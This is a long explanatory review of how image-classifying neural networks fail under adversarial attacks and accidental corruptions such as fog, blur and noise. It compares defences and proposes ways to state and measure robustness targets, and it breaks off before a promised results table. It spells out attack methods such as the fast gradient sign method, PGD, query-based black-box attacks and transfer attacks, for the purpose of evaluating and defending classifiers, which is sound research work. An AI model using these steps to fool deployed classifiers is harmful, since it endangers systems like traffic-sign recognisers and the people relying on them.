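# Defending neural networks against both deliberate attacks and accidental noise

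## Attacks, accidental corruption and the kinds of defence

A neural network that classifies images can fail on a picture that a person reads easily, either because an attacker has altered the picture to cause an error or because of fog, a moving camera or heavy file compression. A perturbation is any change to an input that does not change its correct label. A deliberate perturbation that makes the network err produces an adversarial example, and an accidental perturbation is called a corruption. The alteration in an adversarial example can be very hard to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures that look identical to the human eye, where a network recognises a panda in one and misclassifies the other. Corruptions are usually visible, but people cope with most of them.

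### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

A classifier is a function f that assigns an input x one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a row of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour, usually on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The network computes a score for every label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters, usually written θ, which are often millions of adjustable numbers.

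Training measures error with a loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability and large otherwise. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

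Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the parameters θ and lower the loss, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. Each entry in this gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if one pixel's value went up slightly while θ stayed fixed. An attacker raises the loss by brightening pixels with positive entries and darkening those with negative ones.

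### How large a change the attacker may make

No network can withstand every change, since enough change turns the panda into a picture of something else. Researchers therefore choose a norm, which measures the size of a change δ, and a norm bound ε, the largest size they allow. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, explain the usual choices. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. It stays small when many pixels change slightly. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a bound on it limits each pixel separately but lets the attacker alter all of them. A less common measure, L0, counts the altered pixels.

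A standard bound is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the bound amounts to eight brightness levels. The attacker may set a pixel at level 120 anywhere from 112 to 128, and may change every other pixel by up to eight levels too. A pixel at level 252 can rise only to 255, because the result must still be a valid image.

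*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses an L-infinity bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. It also ranks CIFAR-10 defences under an L2 bound of 0.5. The two CIFAR-10 bounds allow different attacks. Each image holds 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 bound. Under the L2 bound, an attacker could change a single value by 127/255, which the L-infinity bound forbids. Researchers chose these thresholds so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. Croce and colleagues regard resistance to such small changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

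### Two attacks that follow the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single gradient calculation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label and finds the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker then uses only the sign of each gradient entry, adding ε to the pixel value where the sign is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Each pixel therefore moves by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss.

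Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such tiny changes to the way they add up across pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. With thousands of pixels, this shift is large even when ε is small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they set ε to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and one of their networks misread 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

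The weakness of a single step is that the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image. Farther away, another direction may be worse for the network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it at the centre of both attack and defence:

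xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest value inside it. The attack starts from a random point in the range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set a bound of eight levels and a step size of two. Suppose the pixel whose original level is 120 starts at 117 and its gradient stays positive. It moves to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so the projection puts it back to 128. If changes to other pixels turn its gradient negative, the pixel moves down again.

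Taking more steps makes the attack stronger. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The similar losses are good evidence for this conjecture but do not prove it, and an attack's failure to find an adversarial example does not show that none exists.

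As described, both methods push the image away from its correct label towards any wrong one. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead picks a wrong label in advance and changes the image to lower the loss for that label.

### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient requires the network's parameters, so both methods are white-box attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as someone with full knowledge of the system, including its defences. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do tests a system against the worst-case opponent.

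A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by altering the input slightly and recording how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

A transfer attack avoids most of those queries, because adversarial examples made on one network often work on another. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used 800 queries to train a substitute model that imitated a commercial classifier, then made adversarial examples on the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. But the share of examples that transfer can be anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the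 models and the data, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

A defence can look much better than it is when the adversarial examples used to test it were made on a different network. Mądry and colleagues' network had 50.0% accuracy when they attacked it directly with seven-step PGD, and 64.2% when they made the examples on an independently trained copy. When they used a copy trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the figure for unaltered images.

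Attackers outside the laboratory may not use gradients at all. NIST describes an analysis of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The analysts found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking and blurring. Blur is also one of the most common accidental flaws in photographs, so it can be either a deliberate attack or accidental corruption.

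### The families of corruption

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the list of corruptions that most later work on images uses. The list has 15 types of corruption in four families, and each type has five levels of severity.

| Family | Corruption | Everyday cause or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light |
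| | Shot noise | Light arrives in discrete units |
| | Impulse noise | Bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus | Image out of focus |
| | Frosted glass | Window or panel in front of the lens |
| | Motion | Camera moving quickly |
| | Zoom | Camera approaching an object rapidly |
| Weather | Snow, fog | Obscured objects |
| | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window |
| | Brightness | Changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting and the object's colour |
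| | Elastic transformation | Small regions stretch or contract |
| | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image |
| | JPEG compression | Lossy file storage |

Software generates all of these corruptions from clean photographs and varies them, so each image has its own fog cloud. Only the noise family changes separate pixels at random. Fog and snow cover whole regions, and an elastic transformation shifts parts of the picture. Many of these corruptions change pixels by far more than eight brightness levels, which puts them outside the bounds that defences against attacks usually assume. However, they are not tailored to the weaknesses of a particular network.

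### Changed inputs and new classes

Both kinds of perturbation give the network inputs that differ from its training data, a difference statisticians call a distribution shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. In its example, a network that has learned to recognise dogs from pictures taken on grass is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, and the correct label is still "dog".

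Semantic shift instead changes the meaning of the input, typically by introducing a new class. A network that knows only cats and dogs has no correct label for a fox. Both kinds of shift can affect the same system. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts driving at night, when the categories are familiar but performance may drop, with encountering a bicycle for the first time, when the system has no class for it.

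*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counts adversarial examples as covariate shift, and corruptions belong there too. In both cases the input has a correct label, and the network should find it. The paper holds that the network should make no prediction under semantic shift, where the input belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. The phrase "out-of-distribution input" covers both kinds of shift. This causes some confusion, because a detector built to reject foxes may be of little use if it also rejects every dog photographed in the rain.

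### Worst case and average case

Withstanding attacks and withstanding corruptions are different goals, even though both ask for the correct label. The first requires the network to be right under the worst change in a set. For a test image x with label y, it asks for a high value of

Pr over (x, y) [ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

This is the share of images on which no allowed change produces an error. Mądry and colleagues express the same goal in terms of the loss, as finding parameters θ that minimise the highest loss within the bound, averaged over examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the worst-case goal with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, their version applies the same change to every image, whereas PGD computes a separate change for each, which is the harder test.

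The second goal concerns changes that come from a distribution C, ideally one that matches how often each corruption occurs in real use:

Pr over (x, y) and c from C [ f(c(x)) = y ]

Here c is a corruption, such as fog at severity three, and c(x) is the corrupted image. Rare failures have little effect under this formula. Suppose that on every test image, one in a thousand allowed changes causes an error. If changes arrive at random, the network is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can find the bad change can make it fail on every image.

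Real networks can be far more vulnerable to deliberate changes than to random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered MNIST digits by an average of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, and one small network misclassified all of them. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as strong, made the same network misclassify 5% of the digits.

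### Two fields that grew apart

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. In 2004 researchers defeated simple spam filters by editing messages, and Serban and colleagues observe that much of the early work concerned security systems, such as spam and virus filters. Szegedy and colleagues extended the subject to neural networks used for any purpose. They searched for the smallest L2 change to an input that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and sample they tried, they found a barely visible change that caused an error. They coined the term "adversarial examples".

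Research on accidental corruption had different origins. Speech researchers had long concentrated on street noise and background chatter because these were always present and still unsolved. Image studies in 2016 and 2017 tested particular types of blur and noise, and found that training on one type did not necessarily help with another. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave this work a common benchmark in 2019. They noted that many papers at the time used "robustness" to mean only resistance to attacks.

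Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that vulnerability to attacks and vulnerability to accidental corruption are one phenomenon, but the division has lasted. *AR2* (2025), a paper on repairing networks against corruption, still presents the two as separate types of robustness with separate defences. Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues surveyed both together in *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations* (2024) and knew of no earlier survey that had connected them.

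### The kinds of defence

Sayyed and colleagues divide defences into those that make the network itself resilient and those that add a second classifier to pick out perturbed inputs. In finer detail, the main families are these:

- Adversarial training makes fresh adversarial examples against the current network and trains on them.
- Data augmentation trains on altered copies of the data, chosen without regard to the network's weaknesses.
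- Combined training aims at attacks and corruptions in the same training run.
- Purification uses a generative model to remove the perturbation before classification.
- Certified defences, such as randomised smoothing and formal verification, prove that no change within a stated distance can alter the answer.
- Detection flags altered or unfamiliar inputs so that the system can decline to answer.
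- Test-time adaptation adjusts the network to the inputs that arrive while it is in use.

NIST identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the approaches that have held up against stronger attacks, though they reduce accuracy or require more computation. This assessment covers only deliberate attacks.

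## How errors in random noise and weakness to attacks are connected

One defence can work against both attacks and accidental corruption only if the two weaknesses have something in common. Ford and colleagues argue that they have the same cause. Their argument is strongest for random noise, where an exact formula for simple classifiers and a theorem for all classifiers support it. It is much weaker for corruptions such as fog.

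### Aligned and random changes

In Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum example, small changes to the inputs add up when each has the same sign as its weight. Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and all the weights have the same magnitude w. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by 3,072·ε·w. If each change is instead equally likely to be +ε or −ε, independently of the others, most of the contributions cancel, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of √3,072·ε·w, or about 55·ε·w. The aligned change therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one, even though both changes have the same size under any of the usual norms.

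Real networks have curved decision boundaries, the surfaces where the scores of two labels are equal. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the square-root rule still holds if the curvature is small enough. Noise in a random direction must then be roughly √n times as long as the smallest adversarial change before the label flips. They measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it. For 3,072 inputs, their proof requires the ball's radius to be more than 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. They could not measure curvature directly in so many dimensions, but in two-dimensional slices the boundary between any two classes looked nearly straight.

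Fawzi and colleagues also studied a case between random noise and a full attack. They chose m random directions in an n-dimensional input and looked for the smallest harmful change that used only those directions. The predicted length is √(n/m) times that of the unrestricted attack, so an attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions can do the same harm with a change only ten times as long. In tests on 1,000 images for each of four networks, with m as low as n/100, the measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. They also built one change only from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

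### From a noise error rate to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues turn this geometry into a relation between two measurable quantities. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a correctly classified image. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. The classifier errs when this number exceeds the distance D to the boundary. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

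D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies when σ is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at an L2 distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy is at distance σ√n, which is 5.54 for 3,072 input dimensions, more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error. With only three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be at distance 0.17, closer than the nearest error.

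The formula also shows that a much lower error rate in noise adds little protection against attacks. With σ still at 0.1, cutting the rate from one in a hundred to one in a million increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48, which is still within the L2 bound of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues' networks had error rates far above one in a million. One trained on noise with a σ of 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

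To test the formula on real networks, they measured the σ at which each network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most images fell close to the line for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most from that line, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would predict. This suggests that adversarial training adds some protection that noise tests do not measure, although PGD gives only an upper limit on the true distance.

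Another limit is that the error rate for one wrong label is a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind. With σ at 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet panda picture "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance the formula gives for "miniature poodle".

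### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The formula assumes a flat boundary, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality needs no assumption about the classifier. Let E be the set of inputs on which it errs, and μ the share of noisy copies that fall in E. Then, for any distance ε,

Pr[ a noisy copy is within ε of E ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

Setting the right-hand side to one half gives ε = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most this ε. In the earlier example, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no other shape with the same error rate can keep errors farther from the noisy images.

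The inequality applies to attacks that start from noisy images, but attackers usually start from clean ones. A classifier could be right on everything within 5.71 of a particular clean image and wrong on everything beyond. With σ at 0.1, it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies of that image, and the median noisy copy would be about 0.17 from the nearest error, as the inequality allows, even though the clean image would be 5.71 away. The inequality alone therefore cannot show that errors in noise imply adversarial examples near clean images. That conclusion depends on the decision boundaries being nearly flat, which is an experimental finding.

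For noisy images, the theorem does set a practical limit. Ford and colleagues ran PGD on five networks, starting from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The median distance to the nearest error found was already close to the maximum the theorem allows. Networks like these can become harder to attack at noisy images only by making fewer mistakes in noise. Randomised smoothing instead uses the geometry of Gaussian noise to prove a minimum distance within which the answer cannot change.

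### The exception on handwritten digits

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against attacks was an exception. It withstood small L-infinity changes, but Ford and colleagues found it less accurate than an ordinary network under most kinds of noise. Under Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When they turned each pixel black with a probability of 0.2, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

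The likely reason is thresholding. Most pixels in MNIST are close to black or white, so a network can round each one to the nearer extreme and erase any small change. With a cut-off at 0.5, a change of 0.2 to a black pixel has no effect. Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3 would still push about one black pixel in twenty over the cut-off, and thresholding cannot undo a change that turns a white pixel black. Thresholding also makes the boundary far from flat, so the formula no longer applies. The method is much less useful for colour photographs, which have many intermediate values, but the MNIST case shows that a network can become more resistant to a bounded attack without becoming more resistant to noise.

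### What each kind of training does to other corruptions

Ford and colleagues next compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on attacks and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation varied between 0 and 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise |
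|---|---|---|---|
| Average over corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Most severe fog | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Most severe contrast change | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy in noise, and training on noise gave some resistance to small attacks, though less than adversarial training did. But both greatly reduced accuracy under fog and changed contrast, and the gains on blur were uneven. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 29 points under frosted-glass blur but lowered it by two under defocus blur. Increasing the training noise to a range of σ up to 0.4 reduced average corruption accuracy to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

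The same study tested several published ImageNet defences that alter the image before classification, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, and random resizing and padding. Earlier work had shown that these relied on gradient masking, which hides the gradients that attacks use. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend noise as a quick test for false defences. Failing it is a useful warning sign, but the MNIST network would have failed despite its real resistance to small changes.

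Gains in robustness to noise can also be very specific. The public ImageNet version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark stores its corrupted pictures as JPEG files. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but 10% on the stored files, which look almost the same to a person. Averaged over all five severities, training on noise raised accuracy by 27 points in memory and by less than four on the files. The network had learned to handle noise that was independent from pixel to pixel, and compression slightly disturbs that independence.

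### An explanation by image frequency

The geometry of random noise does not predict the harm under fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked for an explanation in the frequencies of an image. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad changes of light and colour, and high frequencies carry differences between neighbouring pixels. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, while fog and contrast changes affect mainly the low ones.

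Networks can use either low-frequency or high-frequency information to classify images. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% when only low-frequency blobs of colour remained, and about 50% when only high-frequency detail that people could barely see remained. They then added wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the errors. The normally trained network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noise greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. In a separate test with noise confined to a narrow low-frequency band, the normally trained network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

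On this account, both kinds of training teach the network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disrupt. An experiment by Yin and colleagues supports this idea. A network with a filter that removes high frequencies from its input had an average corruption accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 81.0% for an adversarially trained network and 77.3% for an ordinary one. The filtered network too lost accuracy under fog and contrast changes. Much of adversarial training's benefit under corruption may therefore come from discarding fine detail, which does not require resistance to attack.

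Filtering does not stop attacks, however. Adversarial changes aimed at the ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, while those aimed at the adversarially trained network were mostly at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues expect defences such as JPEG compression to fail because an attacker can search whatever frequencies a filter leaves.

The account's prediction is also wrong at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. This lowered accuracy under the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because natural images contain so little there, but that it needs the low ones. Frequency is therefore a good guide to which corruptions adversarial training will help with, but designing training noise to match a corruption's frequencies is a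 poor way to fix the rest.

### The case for independence

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded that the two are independent. They trained networks to sort ImageNet pictures into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. Their robustness score is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss. Training on ten common perturbations raised the average score on those perturbations from 0.85 to 0.97, but raised the score under a white-box PGD attack only from 0.00 to 0.01. Training on PGD examples left the average score for common perturbations at 0.85.

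The average did not change because large gains on some distortions offset large losses on others. Training on PGD examples raised the score for Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94. It lowered the score for reduced contrast from 0.87 to 0.75 and for shifted images from 0.89 to 0.81. Ford and colleagues found the same pattern, though they did not test shifted images. The averages differ because Laugros and colleagues kept only one type of noise and one of blur, reasoning that training on one type protected against the others, and added shifts, rotations and flips. With more kinds of noise in the benchmark, the average would have risen.

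Even on the same corruptions, whether adversarial training appears to help can depend on how the results are averaged. Yin and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy by almost four points but made the mean corruption error 8% worse. That measure divides the error under each corruption by an ordinary network's error under the same corruption, then averages the ratios, so small losses on easy corruptions weigh heavily. Under changed brightness, for example, the error rate rose from 5% to 13%, a ratio of more than 2.5.

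The failure of ordinary augmentation against attacks is stronger evidence for Laugros and colleagues' view, because it does not depend on an average over unlike corruptions. It still fits the noise formula, since making fewer mistakes in noise moves the nearest error only slightly farther away. Such a small gain would hardly show under their attacks, which changed pixels by about 1 to 13 brightness levels out of 255. "Independent" is therefore too strong a description of the mechanism, but it is a fair practical warning against relying on training with common corruptions to stop an attacker.

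### General arguments for a connection

Sayyed and colleagues give broader reasons for treating the two problems together. The first, a formal one, is that either kind of perturbation can be written as a change δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). But this describes every change that alters the network's answer, including noise, where adversarial training helps, and fog, where such training hurts, so it gives no way to predict whether a defence will transfer.

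Networks also tend to be overconfident under both random noise and attacks. This is a reason to look for shared detection methods, since a system might flag both by correcting its confidence. Lowering confidence does not correct a wrong label, however, and a network can be equally confident in two wrong answers for different reasons.

Their argument from activations, a network's internal values, is weaker still. In the work they cite, adversarial examples activate a network's filters fairly evenly, whereas out-of-distribution inputs produce unusually high values in some filters. These high values also come mainly from inputs of new classes, so they have little bearing on a foggy picture of a familiar class.

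A 2021 theoretical result by Yi and colleagues, which Sayyed and colleagues also cite, comes closer to a prediction. It gives an upper limit on a network's error when the distribution of inputs changes, and the limit is lower for networks that resist small perturbations. Yi and colleagues found that adversarial training improved performance on shifted data, as the result suggests. But lowering this limit does not guarantee a lower error under every corruption, so the losses under fog are compatible with the result.

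### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have compared far more networks and found a modest connection. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 118 image classifiers. They compared robust accuracy with average scores on a group of tests covering distortions, such as reduced contrast, and out-of-distribution images. These averages explained at most 27% of the variance in robust accuracy, and the correlation was statistically significant only at norm bounds of a quarter and half a brightness level, far below the usual bounds. Here too the average hides opposing effects, since the correlations for individual tests ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

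*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) extends the comparison to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture. Across 76 models, resistance to L2 attacks correlated positively but not strongly with performance under the worst of 15 corruptions. L-infinity attacks with a bound of 8/255 made almost every model fail completely, so the results varied too little to reveal any relation. The paper concludes that progress on one problem may not bring progress on the other. However, correlations across existing models cannot show what adding a particular defence to one of them would do.

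An experiment that changed one network at a time also suggests that errors on corrupted images and weakness to attacks have separate causes. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), researchers narrowed an internal bottleneck in a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to a fifth of its widest setting. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and accuracy on clean images also fell. The evidence for separate causes is weak because accuracy under attack was low throughout and had little room to fall. The experiment does show that a network can handle corruption fairly well and still have almost no resistance to attack.

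The evidence on defences built for attacks is more hopeful. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that caption pictures and answer questions about them. Models with certain adversarially trained image encoders, the components that turn a picture into input for the language model, performed better than the comparison models under every type and severity of corruption. The comparison models were also built to resist attacks, so the result shows that some forms of adversarial training handle corrupted images much better than others, but it does not measure the gain over an ordinary encoder.

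## Stating what the network must withstand and measuring it

A network's accuracy under attack is a poor predictor of its accuracy in fog, so anyone who needs both has to set a target for each and test them separately. In a traffic-sign recogniser, for example, a camera in a car photographs the road, a program cuts out each sign, and a network gives the cut-out image one of 43 labels, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Fog, a dirty lens or file compression can corrupt the image by accident. An attacker could put stickers on the sign, or break into the car's software and alter the image before it reaches the network.

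### Writing the requirement

Engineers can test a requirement only if it specifies which changes it covers, how large they may be, who or what makes them, and how often the network may fail. These targets for the sign recogniser are illustrative:

| Change | Largest size | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered digital image | 4/255 in the L-infinity norm | Attacker who knows the network and its defences | No error found on 80% of test signs |
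| Stickers | 5% of the sign's area | Attacker who owns the same model of car | No error found on 90% of test signs |
| Sensor noise | 8/255 for each value, at random | Camera in low light | On 99% of test signs, 99.9% of noisy copies correct |
| Fog, snow, blur, compression | Severity five | Weather and equipment | 95% correct on average, and 85% for each type |

The two attackers need separate rows because their powers differ. Stickers can change a pixel by any amount, but only in a small area, and they have to work from many distances and angles. An attacker who owns the car can test designs for as long as they like, so limiting the number of queries would give little protection.

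A single large norm bound, though simpler, cannot cover everything, because some changes of a given size alter what an image shows and others do not. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a rose hip. The photograph still showed a rose hip after Gaussian noise, motion blur or stronger colours, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255, but another change of the same size turned it into a picture of a different class. Similarly, a bound large enough to include thick fog would also let an attacker repaint a 30 sign as an 80 sign, and a network that kept answering "30" would then be wrong.

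Muthukumar and colleagues propose measuring a change by its direction as well as its size. Their measure, projected displacement, uses the directions from an image towards images of other classes. For each direction, it divides the distance the change moves the image that way by the distance the image could move before its true label changed. The threat is the largest of these ratios. Fog can alter every pixel and still score low if it barely moves a 30 sign closer to an 80 sign. In practice the directions come from training images, so the measure depends on how well those images cover the other classes. Listing each type of change with its own limit, as in the table, is cruder but easier to check.

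### Impossible, rare or uncommon on average

Requiring that a network never fail calls for a mathematical proof, and the requirement cannot cover every conceivable input. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports an argument by Leino and colleagues that any classifier that can give more than one answer has inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change alters the answer. A realistic requirement therefore covers a stated share of test images or, as Leino and colleagues chose, lets the network decline to answer near a boundary.

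A requirement that failure be rare limits, for each image, the share of changes that cause an error. A requirement on average accuracy is weaker because the average does not show how errors are spread across images. A network with 95% accuracy could misread every sign 5% of the time, or it could misread 5% of the signs every time. A car photographs each sign many times as it approaches. If the errors in different frames are independent, taking the majority answer from five frames cuts a 5% error rate to about 0.1%, but voting does not help with a sign that the network misreads in every frame. Sensor noise is closer to the independent case because it is new in each frame, whereas fog stays much the same.

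### Measures between the average and the worst case

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the network's answer stays correct under a random change to one particular input:

PR(x) = Pr over δ from P [ f(x + δ) = y ]

P is the distribution of changes, such as uniform noise within a norm bound. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the idea to Webb and colleagues (2018) and defines failure as any wrong label scoring at least as high as the correct one.

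A related measure is the worst of k random draws. A tester applies k independent random changes to an image, and the network passes only if it is right every time, which happens with probability PR(x)ᵏ. This measure equals probabilistic robustness when k is one and approaches the worst case as k grows.

Suppose a test set contains four signs, and each can undergo 1,000 equally likely changes. The worst-case column records whether the network withstands all 1,000 changes to each sign.

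| Sign | Harmful changes | Probabilistic robustness | Passes 10 draws | Passes 100 draws | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Correct |
| Give way | 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | Wrong |
| No entry | 20 | 98.0% | 81.7% | 13.3% | Wrong |
| Speed limit 50 | 300 | 70.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | Wrong |
| Average | | 92.0% | 70.9% | 50.9% | 25% |

The same network therefore scores 92% or 25%, depending on the measure. Even with 1,000 draws, the average score would be 34%, because the draws would miss the one harmful change to the give-way sign more than a third of the time.

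*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) proposes a sliding scale between average and worst-case loss. The method raises the loss to a power q, averages it over random changes and takes the q-th root. When q is 1, the result is the ordinary average, and larger values of q give more weight to the largest losses. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, a give-way sign misread under one in 1,000 random changes scores 0.001 at q = 1, about 0.50 at q = 10 and 0.93 at q = 100. The scale is useful for comparing networks, but an engineer would find it hard to explain why a car needs a q of 10 and could more easily justify a tolerated failure rate.

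*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes robustness to most changes instead of all. The matching score is the share of images whose probabilistic robustness reaches a threshold. In the example, three of the four signs reach 95%, but only two reach 99%. The sign recogniser's sensor-noise target uses this kind of score so that very good results on easy signs can't hide a sign that fails often.

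Scores of this kind can be very high for networks with no resistance to attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 networks under both random changes and attacks. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, with random changes drawn uniformly up to a limit on the 0-to-1 pixel scale:

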